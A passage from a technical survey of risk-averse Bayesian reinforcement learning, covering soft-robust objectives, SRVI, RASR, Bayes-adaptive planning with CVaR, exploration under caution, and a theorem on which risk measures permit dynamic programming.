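where π̂ is the chosen policy, P\* the true model and ρ̂ the planner's own estimate of the return. A negative average is the optimizer's curse. They prove that for λ = 0 the average surprise is exactly zero.

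Given a dataset, the posterior is the distribution of the true model, so the average of R(π̂, P\*) is the policy's mean return over the posterior. If λ = 0, the estimate ρ̂ equals this mean, so the surprise averages zero for each dataset and therefore over all datasets. If λ is positive, the estimate is at most the posterior mean because CVaR never exceeds the mean, so the average surprise is zero or positive.

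The proof doesn't require π̂ to be optimal, so even a poor policy has zero expected surprise if the planner evaluates it by averaging over the posterior. But the prior must match the distribution that true models are drawn from. If the prior is too optimistic, the policy will perform worse on average than the planner predicts.

A planner that uses the average model P̄ reports R(π̂, P̄), which generally differs from the posterior mean return. In the door example, it may choose to try the left door every time, expecting a return of 0.91 but earning 0.50 on average. In the machine example, it underestimates the return instead, but the overestimates and underestimates need not cancel out. A planner that picks the policy with the highest computed return tends to pick one whose return is overestimated under the average model.

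Lobo and colleagues tested this on MDPs with five states and three actions. They drew true models from a uniform Dirichlet prior and generated 100 transitions from each with a random policy. Planning with the observed frequencies led to substantial disappointment on average. Planning with the average model reduced it slightly, and optimizing the static objective eliminated it.

### Exact solutions and policy gradient

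Finding the best policy for the static objective is NP-hard even for a risk-neutral agent (λ = 0), whereas planning with the average model is an ordinary MDP problem. The difficulty therefore comes from assuming one fixed model, not from risk aversion. Each model would be easy to solve on its own, but the agent must use the same policy in all of them because it does not know which one it faces.

Lobo and colleagues' exact method, SR-MILP, expresses this requirement as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It works with a finite sample of models from the posterior. Its main variables are the occupancy frequencies u(s, a, ω), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s under model ω, multiplied by that model's probability f_ω. For each model, linear constraints ensure that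 the frequencies are consistent with its transition probabilities. A variable π(s, a), which must be 0 or 1, marks the chosen action, and the constraint

u(s, a, ω) ≤ π(s, a) · f_ω / (1 − γ)

prevents the agent from using any other action in any model. The return under each model is linear in u, and so is the CVaR once the program includes its cut-off value and each model's shortfall as variables.

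With 51 states, five actions and 100 models, the program has 255 binary variables and 25,500 frequencies. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, 2021) notes that exact methods for such problems had handled only small MDPs. SR-MILP also finds only deterministic policies, so its policy would earn 0.50 in the door example. Lobo and colleagues see some benefit in this restriction, because choosing treatments at random outside a trial may be unethical and randomised policies are harder to diagnose.

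Policy gradient methods avoid the integer program. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) prove in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* that the gradient of a coherent risk measure is an average of the gradients under the individual models, weighted by the adversary's worst-case weights. For CVaR at 10%, this means averaging the gradients under the worst tenth of the models for the current policy. The method can train neural networks, but it may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal because the objective is not convex in the policy's parameters.

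Chen and Bowling's k-of-N measure, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes, draws N models from the posterior and averages the policy's returns under the k models where it does worst. With suitable k and N, this approximates CVaR. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed number of periods but grows exponentially with that number, because the policy may depend on the whole history.

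### SRVI and its two approximations

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues propose soft-robust value iteration (SRVI), which replaces the static objective with a rectangular robust MDP in two steps.

1. For each reweighted posterior ξ, replace the average return over models with the return in the average model, Σ ξ_ω P^ω.
2. Let the adversary choose ξ separately in every state, which makes the ambiguity set rectangular.

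If the adversary may also choose separately for each action, each backup becomes simple:

V(s) = maxₐ { (1 − λ) E[X(s, a)] + λ CVaR_α[X(s, a)] },

where X(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], and the mean and the CVaR are taken over the posterior. The planner calculates X(s, a) for each sampled model and sorts the results to find the tail. When the adversary's choice has to be the same for all actions in a state, the backup is a linear program and the best policy may randomise. For problems with many states, SRVI simulates episodes in the average model and fits a linear function to the backed-up values.

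In the backup example, where the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 and the posterior corresponds to about 100 observations, the average next-state value has a posterior mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 0.38. Its CVaR at 5% is about 6.02, so λ = 0.5 gives 6.41, a deduction of 0.39 from the mean. With 10,000 observations the deduction would fall to about 0.04. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when the agent applies CVaR at every step, the whole value function's average shortfall from the true value similarly shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of data points. The deduction adapts to the amount of data without retuning, which a soft robust MDP with a fixed β cannot do.

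The first error comes from replacing the average return with the return in an average model. Its size depends on ε₁, the largest L1 distance between the policy's state frequencies under any two posterior models. If these frequencies are the same under every model, ε₁ is zero and the step is exact. The second error, ε₂, arises because the adversary can weight the models differently in different states. It is zero if the models have the same ranking from best to worst in every state and for every action. A drug model might come close to this if a patient who responds poorly does so at every stage of the disease.

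The total loss from using SRVI's policy is at most

(2γ r_max ε₁ + ε₂) / (1 − γ),

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. This bound helps to explain where the method goes wrong but gives a useful guarantee only if the models nearly agree. State frequencies sum to 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9, ε₁ can be as large as 20. Once it exceeds about 1.1, the bound is wider than the whole range of possible returns.

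SRVI's value is also not a reliable lower bound on the static score. Letting the adversary choose separately in each state can only lower the computed value, but using the average model can raise it. With λ = 0, the adversary has no freedom, so SRVI is the same as planning with the average model and would give a value of 0.91 for always trying the left door.

### Pest control and cancer treatment

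Lobo and colleagues compared the methods on a pest-control problem. A farmer observes a pest population, divided into 51 levels, and chooses among five actions that use increasingly potent pesticides. The reward is the crop profit minus the pesticide cost. They fitted a population model to one episode of 300 transitions and drew 100 models from its posterior. They set the tail to the worst 30% of models and λ to 0.5.

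The policy that was best in the average model had the highest mean return, but also a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. The robust policy based on a Bayesian credible region (BCR) reduced this risk but lowered the mean, and still left a long tail of bad outcomes. As λ varied, SR-MILP and SRVI both achieved better combinations of mean and tail return than BCR and RSVF, the method that fits its ambiguity set to the value function. BCR and RSVF have no λ, so Lobo and colleagues imitated its effect by shrinking the two methods' ambiguity sets.

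This comparison favours the soft-robust methods. The experiment used the same 100 models for planning and evaluation, so no other deterministic policy could have beaten SR-MILP on the score it maximises. It also did not measure returns in the true environment, where pest numbers follow a logistic curve. The fitted model assumed exponential growth, so its posterior could be concentrated on wrong predictions at high population levels.

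In the cancer test, the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy, based on four measurements of the tumour. The researchers fitted a Bayesian regression to 600 transitions from 20 simulated patients, then drew one set of models for training and another for testing. (The appendix gives 50 training and 100 test models, while the main text gives the reverse.) They compared SRVI with two neural-network agents, one that averages the next value over models and one that takes the worst. They measured tail performance as the average return under the worst tenth of the models.

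For well-chosen values of λ, SRVI had both a better mean and a better tail return than the other agents. On the training models, raising λ improved the tail and lowering it improved the mean, as expected. This pattern did not fully hold on the test models, which Lobo and colleagues attribute to generalisation error and leave to future work. The small number of models in the tail probably contributes. A tenth of 50 models is only five, so a cautious policy may adapt to the quirks of those five instead of to the posterior's real tail. The pattern also did not fully hold on RiverSwim, a 20-state problem, where SRVI had its best tail return at λ = 0.75, not at λ = 1. A designer therefore cannot assume that a higher λ gives a safer policy unless the sample of models is large enough to represent the tail.

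### RASR: aversion to both kinds of uncertainty

All these objectives average out the randomness of individual runs, so they treat a gamble with known odds as safe, however much a single run could lose. Objectives that penalise only this randomness have the opposite weakness, because they ignore uncertainty about the odds. In an offline navigation test, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compared two agents that minimised the same CVaR of losses. One used only its estimated crash probabilities, and the other also considered a set of plausible alternatives. The first was unsafe until the data contained enough visits to the hazard, while the second avoided the dangerous short cut throughout.

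*RASR* (2022), short for risk-averse soft-robust, combines the two kinds of aversion by applying the same risk measure to the return within each model and then across models. Entropic risk is convenient here because it has the tower property, which means that applying it in two stages gives the same result as applying it once to all the uncertainty together.

Discounting complicates the planning, because entropic risk does not scale in proportion to the return. It does, however, satisfy

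ERM_β[cX] = c · ERM_{cβ}[X],

where ERM_β is the entropic risk with parameter β and c is a positive constant. A factor of γ can therefore move outside the risk measure if β is also multiplied by γ. Repeating this at every step gives the Bellman equation

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ ERM_{βγᵗ}[ r(s, a) + γVₜ₊₁(s′) ],

where the next state s′ follows the posterior-average model. The planner solves this backwards from a final period. Some optimal policy is deterministic and needs no memory beyond the current state and the time.

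The changing risk level also helps with infinite horizons, because the planner can switch to the ordinary risk-neutral policy after T steps, once βγᵗ is small. The resulting loss is at most

β(Δr)² γ²ᵀ / ( 8(1 − γ)² ),

where Δr is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Δr = 1, 34 steps are enough to keep the loss below 0.01.

Because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, *RASR* also uses entropic value at risk, or EVaR. At tail level α it is

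EVaR_α[X] = max over β > 0 of { ERM_β[X] + (log α)/β }.

EVaR is coherent and never exceeds CVaR at the same level. At 25%, the ten-model returns have an EVaR of 1.7 and a CVaR of 4. EVaR lacks the tower property, but its definition contains a maximum over β, so the planner can solve the entropic problem for many values of β and keep the best policy. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1 and a 1% tail, about 76 values guarantee a result within 0.1 of the optimum. Benyamine and colleagues characterise which risk measures allow dynamic programming in the static and resampled settings.

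The experiments compared policies by their EVaR at the 1% level on three standard problems. Selected results are below, with higher values better.

| Method | RiverSwim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR with EVaR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| Entropic risk with constant β | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| Average model, risk-neutral (Derman) | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |
| SRVI | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| BCR | 34 | −8,731 | 281 |

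The risk-neutral policy did badly in RiverSwim, where a small amount of model uncertainty has a large effect on the return. SRVI and BCR were too cautious in the population problem, where model uncertainty is large but matters little. Keeping β constant over time also worsened results in that problem. RASR did best on all three problems, but the comparison used the measure that RASR maximises and drew a new model at every step, as RASR assumes. SRVI and BCR are designed for uncertainty about one fixed model.

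That assumption makes the method tractable, but it also means that the spread of the posterior has no effect. At each step, the average of exp(−βV(s′)) over models and next states depends only on the average transition probabilities, so RASR is equivalent to a risk-averse MDP with the posterior-average model. It treats an action with a well-established 60% chance of success the same as one whose chance is equally likely to be 40% or 80%.

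Suppose an agent must commit to one action for ten periods and earns 1 for each success, without discounting. With β = 1, RASR gives both actions a score of 4.77. If the unknown chance stays fixed for all ten periods, the correct entropic score for the second action is 3.59, because a low draw of that chance reduces the expected reward in every period. The agent should then prefer a sure total of 4 to the second action, but RASR ranks the second action higher.

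## Risk-averse Bayesian agents that learn while acting

An objective defined over a fixed posterior leaves out what the agent will learn from its own actions, such as which of the two doors is locked. To plan for this learning, the planner has to include the agent's belief in the state.

### The belief as part of the state

Michael Duff's 2002 thesis developed this idea as the Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. Its state is a pair (s, μ), where μ is the current posterior over transition models. After the agent takes action a and lands in s′, Bayes' rule turns μ into a new posterior μ′. The Bellman equation is

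V(s, μ) = maxₐ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, μ′) ],

where P̄ is the average transition model under μ. Planning with the average model would use the same equation with μ in place of μ′. The update is what makes the BAMDP correct when one unknown model holds throughout, because each result then changes the estimate for later tries.

A BAMDP is also a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state, in this case the true transition model. In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues coined the name "epistemic POMDP" for the problem an agent faces after training on limited data, when it can still work out from what happens which environment it is in. Ni and colleagues plan in this way from fixed datasets.

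A risk-neutral agent in a BAMDP already values information. Suppose one option pays 0.55 at every step, while an untried option pays 1 with an unknown probability q and otherwise nothing. The prior on q is flat, and the agent has two steps without discounting. Taking the sure reward twice gives 1.10. Trying the other option first gives 0.5 on average. After a success, the posterior mean of q is 2/3, so the agent stays with the option. After a failure it is 1/3, so the agent switches to the sure reward. The total is

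0.5 + ½ · 0.667 + ½ · 0.55 = 1.108.

The agent gives up 0.05 in the first step and gains 0.058 in the second. Information is worth more when the horizon is longer. With two steps left, the untried option is worth trying if the sure reward is below 0.556, and with three steps left the threshold is 0.591. The agent needs no exploration bonus, because the equation already includes the benefit of knowing more.

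However, the plan has a 50% chance of ending with only 0.55, and a risk-neutral agent accepts this for an average gain of 0.008. A cautious agent needs a risk measure, which the designer can apply once to the total return or at every step.

### CVaR of the total return

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the CVaR of the total return in a BAMDP. The return varies both because the model is unknown and because its transitions are random, so a single risk measure covers epistemic and aleatory uncertainty.

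They show that this CVaR is the expected return against an adversary who can distort both the prior over models and the transition probabilities within each model. Along any history, the product of the factors by which the adversary raises these probabilities may not exceed 1/α. At α = 10%, for example, the adversary could make a bad model five times as likely and double the probability of one bad transition in it.

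To compute the best policy, Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game, extending the method of Chow and colleagues for a known MDP. They add a number y to the state, which starts at α and keeps track of the adversary's remaining budget. In each round:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, keeping the total probability at one.
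3. The next state follows the distorted probabilities, and y becomes y · ξ(s′).

Suppose α is 50% and the adversary doubles the probability of a bad outcome from 0.25 to 0.5. If the bad outcome occurs, y rises to 1, the adversary can do nothing more, and the agent maximises its ordinary expected return from then on. If the good outcome occurs, y falls to 0.33 and the agent becomes more cautious.

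The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the RA-BAMCP algorithm searches only part of the game. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. The adversary can choose from infinitely many distortions, so the algorithm starts with a few and adds more as it revisits a position. It uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which distortion to add next.

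In one test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. The probability of winning is unknown, and its prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 10/11 and 1/11. This prior has a mean of 0.91, with most of its weight near 1 and a little near 0. The table shows the final amount of money over 2,000 episodes.

| Agent | CVaR at 3% | CVaR at 20% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
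| Risk-neutral BAMDP | 0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 20% | 0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 3% | 9.98 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| CVaR in the average model, α = 20% | 0 | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| CVaR in the average model, α = 3% | 0 | 10.5 | 15.7 |

Planning with the average model failed at α = 3% because that model underestimates the probability of losing streaks. It puts the probability of losing the first two bets at 0.8%, but under the prior it is 5.0%, because a first loss suggests that the odds are bad. Two bets of 5 can therefore ruin an agent that uses the average model to guard against the worst 3% of outcomes.

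RA-BAMCP at α = 3% avoided ruin by hardly betting. The agent loses a first bet with probability 9%, so the worst 3% of outcomes all begin with a loss. It therefore refuses even a bet of 1, although it would learn a great deal about the odds from a single result.

In the other test, a car crossed a town whose traffic was unknown. At α = 20%, RA-BAMCP had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral agent (27.8 against 21.5) but a lower mean (38.3 against 50.2). At α = 3%, a policy gradient method did slightly better than RA-BAMCP (23.9 against 23.5) but needed about ten hours of training, while the search took about four minutes per episode. Both tests drew the true model from the agent's own prior, so they do not show how the agent performs when its prior is wrong. The search must also compute a posterior at every node of the tree, which rules out complex priors.

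### A risk measure at every step

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, instead apply the risk measure afresh at every step. With rewards in place of their costs, the recursion is

Vₜ(s, μ) = maxₐ ρ_μ( E_P[ r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′, μ′) ] ).

For each model P, the planner averages over the next state, and ρ_μ then measures the risk of that average when P is drawn from the posterior μ, so the agent is averse only to epistemic uncertainty. Nesting makes the recursion possible and ensures that the agent's plan stays optimal as it sees more data.

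Lin and colleagues prove that the nested CVaR objective is at least as pessimistic as one that applies CVaR in the first step and plain averages over the updated posterior afterwards. (In the sentence after their inequality, they state the direction the wrong way round.) The nested objective can be more or less pessimistic than the CVaR of the expected total return under one fixed model.

Suppose the agent must choose the untried option twice, again with a flat prior on q. At α = 50%, the worst half of the prior has an average q of 0.25, so the static CVaR of the total reward is 0.50. The nested value is lower, at 0.47, because the adversary can distort the belief again after seeing the first result. If the agent instead earns 1 only when both tries succeed, the static CVaR is the average of q² over the worst half of the prior, which is 0.083. The nested value is 0.118, so nesting is *less*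 pessimistic in this case. After a success, Bayes' rule updates the agent's original belief, not the distorted one, so the adversary's earlier distortion no longer affects the estimate of q.

Over long plans, the renewed distortions usually matter more. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) illustrates their size in a version that keeps the posterior fixed and takes a quantile at every step. In a problem with 16 states, its result requires the 0.66% quantile to guarantee that the computed value is a lower bound on a policy's true value with 90% posterior probability. The required quantile gets lower as the number of states grows.

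Ma, Chen and Xu (2024), in *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control*, generalise the recursion by replacing the average over next states with a second risk measure. The designer can then set the aversion to each kind of uncertainty separately. Several earlier formulations are special cases:

| Risk measure over models | Risk measure over next states | Resulting problem |
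|---|---|---|
| Not needed, because the model is known | Any | Risk-averse MDP |
| Mean | Mean | BAMDP |
| Any | Mean | Bayesian risk MDP |
| Worst case | Mean | Robust MDP over all models that the posterior allows |

Using two risk measures is more cautious than using one at the same level. For a single try of the untried option, the CVaR of the reward at 80% is 0.375. Applying CVaR at 80% to the reward under each q, and again across values of q, gives 0.28. Each measure lets the adversary raise probabilities by a factor of up to 1.25, so together they allow a factor of up to 1.56. In Rigter and colleagues' formulation, by contrast, the adversary has to divide a single budget between the two kinds of uncertainty.

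Ma and colleagues prove that as the posterior concentrates on the true model, the optimal values and policies converge to those for that model. If the risk measure over next states is not the mean, the limit is still risk-averse, because data cannot remove aleatory uncertainty. In a spread-betting test, their method gave less variable results than standard risk-averse and robust methods, particularly when historical records were few.

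### How fast caution fades

Carrying the belief through the recursion takes a lot of computation, so later work on Bayesian risk MDPs keeps the posterior fixed while planning. The agent solves the problem for its current posterior, acts for a while, updates the posterior and solves the problem again. It learns while acting, but it ignores the value of learning when it plans.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calculates how far the resulting values fall below the true ones when the risk measure is CVaR. Suppose the data contain n observations of the action that a policy takes in some state, and let σ be the standard deviation of the next state's value under the true model. For large n, the risk-averse estimate of the average next value differs from the truth by approximately

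−c(α) · σ/√n + a normal error with standard deviation σ/√n,

where c(α) = φ(z_α)/α, φ is the standard normal density and z_α is the α-quantile of the normal distribution. The constant c(α) is 0.80 at α = 50%, 1.40 at 20% and 2.06 at 5%.

These shortfalls add up over future steps. If they are the same in every state, the total is γ/(1 − γ) times the shortfall of one step, or nine times with γ = 0.9. Because the error is normally distributed, the estimate is not always a lower bound. For a single step, it exceeds the true average about 21% of the time at α = 50% and 2% at α = 5%.

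Song and colleagues replace CVaR with a quantile, which changes the constant from −c(α) to z_α. The new constant z_α is negative for quantiles below the median, zero at the median and positive above it. With 100 observations in the backup example, where the mean is 6.8, the 10% quantile gives about 6.3 and the 90% quantile about 7.3. A low quantile therefore penalizes uncertain actions, and a high one rewards exploring them. Both effects shrink as data accumulate. Their proof also allows the data to come from a single run of the policy, whereas the earlier proof assumed independent samples for every state and action.

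The shortfall shrinks as n grows, but n counts only the tries of one action. If the agent never takes an action, the uncertainty about that action remains, so a cautious agent may never find the best policy.

### When caution prevents learning

Song and colleagues construct an example of this trap. A safe action earns c in every period and reveals nothing. The agent can instead use one period, without reward, to test which of two models is true. It can then use another period, again without reward, to move to a new state, which gives a reward of 1 in every later period if the good model is true and nothing if the bad model is true.

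Let c = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the good model has probability 0.6. The safe action is worth 5. Taking the test and then acting on the result is worth 8.1 in the good model and 4.5 in the bad one. The choice depends on how the agent plans:

| Planning method | Computed value of taking the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30% quantile at every step, belief fixed while planning | 4.50 | Safe action |
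| Average model, belief fixed while planning | 4.86 | Safe action |
| BAMDP, mean return | 6.66 | Test |
| BAMDP, CVaR at 50% | 5.22 | Test |
| BAMDP, CVaR at 40% | 4.50 | Safe action |

An agent that uses the quantile takes the safe action, learns nothing and faces the same decision in the next period. If the good model is true, it loses 3.1 in value every time. Song and colleagues attribute this to the fixed low quantile, but the second row shows that a risk-neutral planner also keeps taking the safe action if it ignores what the test will reveal. A risk-averse planner that counts the value of learning takes the test at any α above about 46%.

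Their experiments on RiverSwim fit this explanation. RiverSwim is a chain of states with a reward of 0.005 near the start and a much larger reward at the far end, which the agent can reach only by persistently swimming against the current. With ten states, agents using the 10%, 30% and 50% quantiles all stayed near the start, and their losses grew almost in proportion to time. The 50% quantile adds almost no pessimism, so pessimism alone cannot explain the failure.

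Even when the agent counts the value of learning, strong enough risk aversion stops exploration. An agent that maximises the CVaR of its total return, choosing between a sure 0.55 and the untried option, never tries the option if α is at most 55%, however long the horizon. The adversary can then restrict q to values below 0.55, so trying the option always lowers the expected return. At α = 80%, the worst part of the prior still includes values of q up to 0.8. A policy that eventually finds the better option earns close to the larger of q and 0.55 per step, which averages 0.59 over the worst 80% of the prior. The agent therefore explores if the horizon is long enough, but with only two steps it does not, even at α = 98%.

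A risk-averse agent explores when what it might discover would help in some of the bad cases it plans for, and when it has enough time left to use the discovery. Refusing to explore is a mistake only if the possible gain is worth the risk. If one trial can cause a lasting loss, or few steps remain, the designer may want the agent to avoid the trial.

### Adding exploration back

One remedy is to plan with random draws from the posterior. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one model, acts optimally for it for a while, then updates the posterior and draws again. It explores because an untested action sometimes looks good in the sampled model. The algorithm in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* instead draws about 1/α models and estimates the CVaR from them. With α = 10%, it uses the worst of ten draws at each backup. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious and untested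 actions less likely to look good.

The usual measure of success is regret, the total gap in value between the best policy and the policies the agent used. If regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss goes to zero. For contextual bandits, in which actions affect only the immediate reward, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of time. But lowering α from 100% to 10% multiplies the bound by more than 100 billion, so the bound guarantees little for a cautious agent. For MDPs, the proof requires an exploration bonus. Song and colleagues object that this bonus is largest when data are scarcest, so it can cancel the agent's caution when caution is most needed.

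In a simulated bandit problem with ten actions, the agents with α = 50% and 20% had lower regret than Thompson sampling. The agent with α = 10% had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest by 200,000. Its caution helped while data were scarce but later kept it from learning.

The best level of caution also depended on how much harm a mistake did. On Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, the best of the tested levels was 1% when an attempt to leave a hole succeeded with probability 0.1. When the probability was 0.6 or 0.8, the best level was 20%. At those probabilities, the agent could learn how easy it was to get out of a hole by falling in, and it lost little by doing so.

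Song and colleagues therefore change the quantile over time. In the kth round of planning, they use the level

αₖ(s, a) = max{ 1 − δ · (ln(2k)/√k) · N(s, a)/N̄, α_min },

where N(s, a) is the number of tries of the action (counted as at least one), N̄ is the average of these numbers over all state-action pairs, and the designer chooses δ and the minimum level α_min. With δ = 1, an action with an average number of tries has the minimum level in round 4, a level of 0.47 in round 100 and 0.90 in round 10,000. An action with a tenth of the average number of tries already has a level of 0.95 in round 100. The agent thus starts out cautious and later favours the actions it has neglected.

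The paper proves that regret, averaged over the prior, grows roughly with the square root of time. On RiverSwim, the adaptive agent reached the far end sooner than Thompson sampling. On a Frozen Lake grid with a tempting shortcut that led into a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9, it again had lower regret than Thompson sampling, which kept drawing models in which the shortcut looked safe. Among the fixed quantiles, 30% generally did better than 50%, but 10% was sometimes worse than 30%.

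However, the schedule gives the highest levels to the least-tested actions whether or not they are dangerous. The agent is cautious about them only in the early rounds, and only while it has tried all actions about equally often. A rarely tried action with catastrophic results would eventually get an optimistic estimate, so the method suits problems in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

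### When the prior is wrong

All these agents rely on a prior, which a BAMDP agent uses both to evaluate its actions and to interpret what it observes. Sharma and colleagues (2019) addressed this reliance with a static risk measure over a finite set of models. They apply the measure to the policy's expected return in each model, so the agent is averse only to epistemic uncertainty. As in the mean-CVaR objective, an adversary reweights the models, but here the policy can adapt to what it observes.

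CVaR gives a lower bound on the policy's average return for every prior that raises no model's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. In the example with the test, α = 80% allows the probability of the bad model to rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Taking the test is then worth 6.3, well above the 5 from the safe action, so the decision is correct even if the designer has overestimated the good model's probability by 0.1. The test is worth taking as long as that probability is above 0.14.

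This protection works only against wrong weights on models already in the prior. If the prior gives the true model probability zero, no reweighting can include it, and the agent will interpret everything it observes using only false models.

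## Which risk measures allow dynamic programming

Including the agent's belief about the model in the state makes planning accurate but computationally demanding. A Bellman equation over the original states alone takes much less computation to solve, and rectangular robust MDPs have one. Benyamine and colleagues work out which other attitudes to model uncertainty also allow such an equation.

### One framework for model uncertainty

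The ambiguity-averse MDP starts from a probability distribution over transition models P. It scores a policy π by ρ(R(π, P)), where ρ is a risk measure and R(π, P) is the expected return, which is random only because P is.

Most of the formulations above correspond to a choice of ρ. The worst case gives a robust MDP, the best case gives an optimistic MDP, a quantile gives percentile optimisation, and a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR gives the soft-robust objective. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) uses entropic risk, which has the Bayesian and robust MDPs as its two limits. The soft robust MDP with a penalised adversary is an exception because it has no distribution over models.

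### What a Bellman equation requires

To evaluate a fixed policy by dynamic programming, a planner needs a backup that uses only the scores of the next states. The natural one computes the immediate reward plus the discounted score of the next state under each model, and then applies ρ across models:

V(s) = ρ( Σₐ π(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] ).

Dynamic programming works for evaluation if the true scores ρ(R(π, P)), one for each starting state, always satisfy this equation. It works for optimisation if the best achievable scores satisfy the same equation with a maximum over action probabilities in front of ρ. When it works for both, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, and the usual algorithms find it.

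Benyamine and colleagues require the equations to hold only for MDPs in which the uncertainty in different states is independent and the possible models form a convex set. Without these restrictions, even worst-case planning would not meet this requirement.

Their simplest example is the machine from the discussion of posterior averages, now with a discount factor of 1/2. It earns 1 per period until it breaks, and its unknown survival probability q is uniform between 0 and 1. There are no decisions to make. For a given q the return is 1/(1 − q/2), and its average over q is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. Putting this value into the backup gives

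1 + ½ · ½ · 1.386 = 1.347,

which is a different number, so even the plain mean fails when one unknown model holds throughout.

The backup multiplies the average survival probability by the average value of a working machine. But a machine that has survived one period probably has a high q, and its average value is 1.545. Using that figure gives the correct value, 1 + ½ · ½ · 1.545 = 1.386. If q were redrawn every period, surviving one period would not make a high q more likely in the next. The value would then be 4/3, and the backup would return exactly that.

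The same calculation for other risk measures shows that some of them pass this particular test:

| Risk measure | True score, static model | After one backup |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |
| 10% quantile | 1.053 | 1.053 |
| CVaR at 50% | 1.151 | 1.144 |
| Mean | 1.386 | 1.347 |
| Best case | 2 | 2 |

The quantile passes because the return depends on one unknown number and rises with it. It fails once errors from several states combine.

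For any monotone and translation-invariant ρ, repeating the backup converges to a unique answer. With the mean, it converges here to 1.333. A planner who uses the wrong measure therefore gets no warning that the algorithm is solving a different problem from the one intended.

### The theorem

The main result covers risk measures that are monotone and law-invariant. Law-invariant means that the score depends only on the probability distribution of the return, not on which model produces which return. All the measures defined in the first section have both properties. Apart from trivial measures that give everything the same score, Benyamine and colleagues prove that the following are the only ones that allow dynamic programming:

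| Assumption about the model | Measures that allow dynamic programming |
|---|---|
| Static: one unknown model throughout | Worst case, best case |
| Resampled: a new model at every step | Worst case, best case, mean |

The same risk measures allow dynamic programming for evaluating policies and for optimising them. This is surprising, because evaluation requires an equation for every stationary policy, while optimisation requires one only for the best scores. It does not help to use one risk measure in the objective and another in the backup, such as a milder CVaR at each step to match a given CVaR overall, because the two measures must be identical if the equations hold for all the MDPs in question.

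### How the proof excludes CVaR and entropic risk

The proof uses one small MDP without decisions. From the start, the agent moves to Left with probability Z and otherwise to Right. The expected return is X from Left and Y from Right. All three quantities are uncertain and independent, and the first move earns nothing. Dynamic programming then requires

ρ( γ[ ZX + (1 − Z)Y ] ) = ρ( γ[ Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y) ] ).

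The left-hand side is the true score, and the right-hand side is the backup, which uses only the scores of Left and Right. The equation must hold for every choice of X, Y and Z, so we can narrow down ρ by checking special cases.

It follows that ρ leaves constants unchanged. Setting Z = 1 then gives ρ(γX) = γρ(X), so multiplying the return by γ must multiply its score by γ. This excludes entropic risk. For example, if X is uniform between 0 and 1, β = 1 and γ = 1/2, the true score ρ(γX) is 0.240, but the backup computes γρ(X), which is 0.229.

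Setting Z = 1/2 shows that the score of a sum of independent returns must equal the sum of their scores. Entropic risk meets this condition, but CVaR does not. For two independent returns, each uniform between 0 and 1, CVaR at 50% is 0.25 for each and 0.67 for their sum, because the two returns are unlikely to be low at the same time. A backup that has only the two separate scores cannot account for this. The 10% quantile fails in the same way, with 0.1 for each return and 0.45 for the sum.

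The next step uses a theorem by Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*. They proved that every monotone, law-invariant measure that adds up over independent quantities and leaves constants unchanged is a weighted average of entropic risk measures with different values of β. Negative values, which favour risk, are allowed, and so are the limits: the mean, the worst case and the best case. (Their theorem needs ρ to be defined for returns with gaps between their possible values. Benyamine and colleagues extend ρ to these by adding independent uniform noise, which fills the gaps, and subtracting the score of the noise.)

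The requirement that doubling every return doubles the score rules out nearly all of these candidates. For entropic risk, doubling every return has the same effect as doubling β and then doubling the score. The weighted average must therefore stay the same when every β in it doubles, so the weight on values from 1 to 2 must equal the weight on values from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on. Infinitely many equal weights have a finite total only if they are all zero. This leaves only the mean, the worst case, the best case and mixtures of the three.

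When Y = 0, the condition requires ρ(ZX) = ρ(Z)ρ(X) for nonnegative X, which rules out the mixtures. For example, suppose ρ is the average of the mean and the worst case, and Z and X are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Then ρ(Z) and ρ(X) are both 0.25, so ρ(ZX) should be 0.0625, but it is 0.125. This leaves the three pure measures, and the machine example rules out the mean in the static case.

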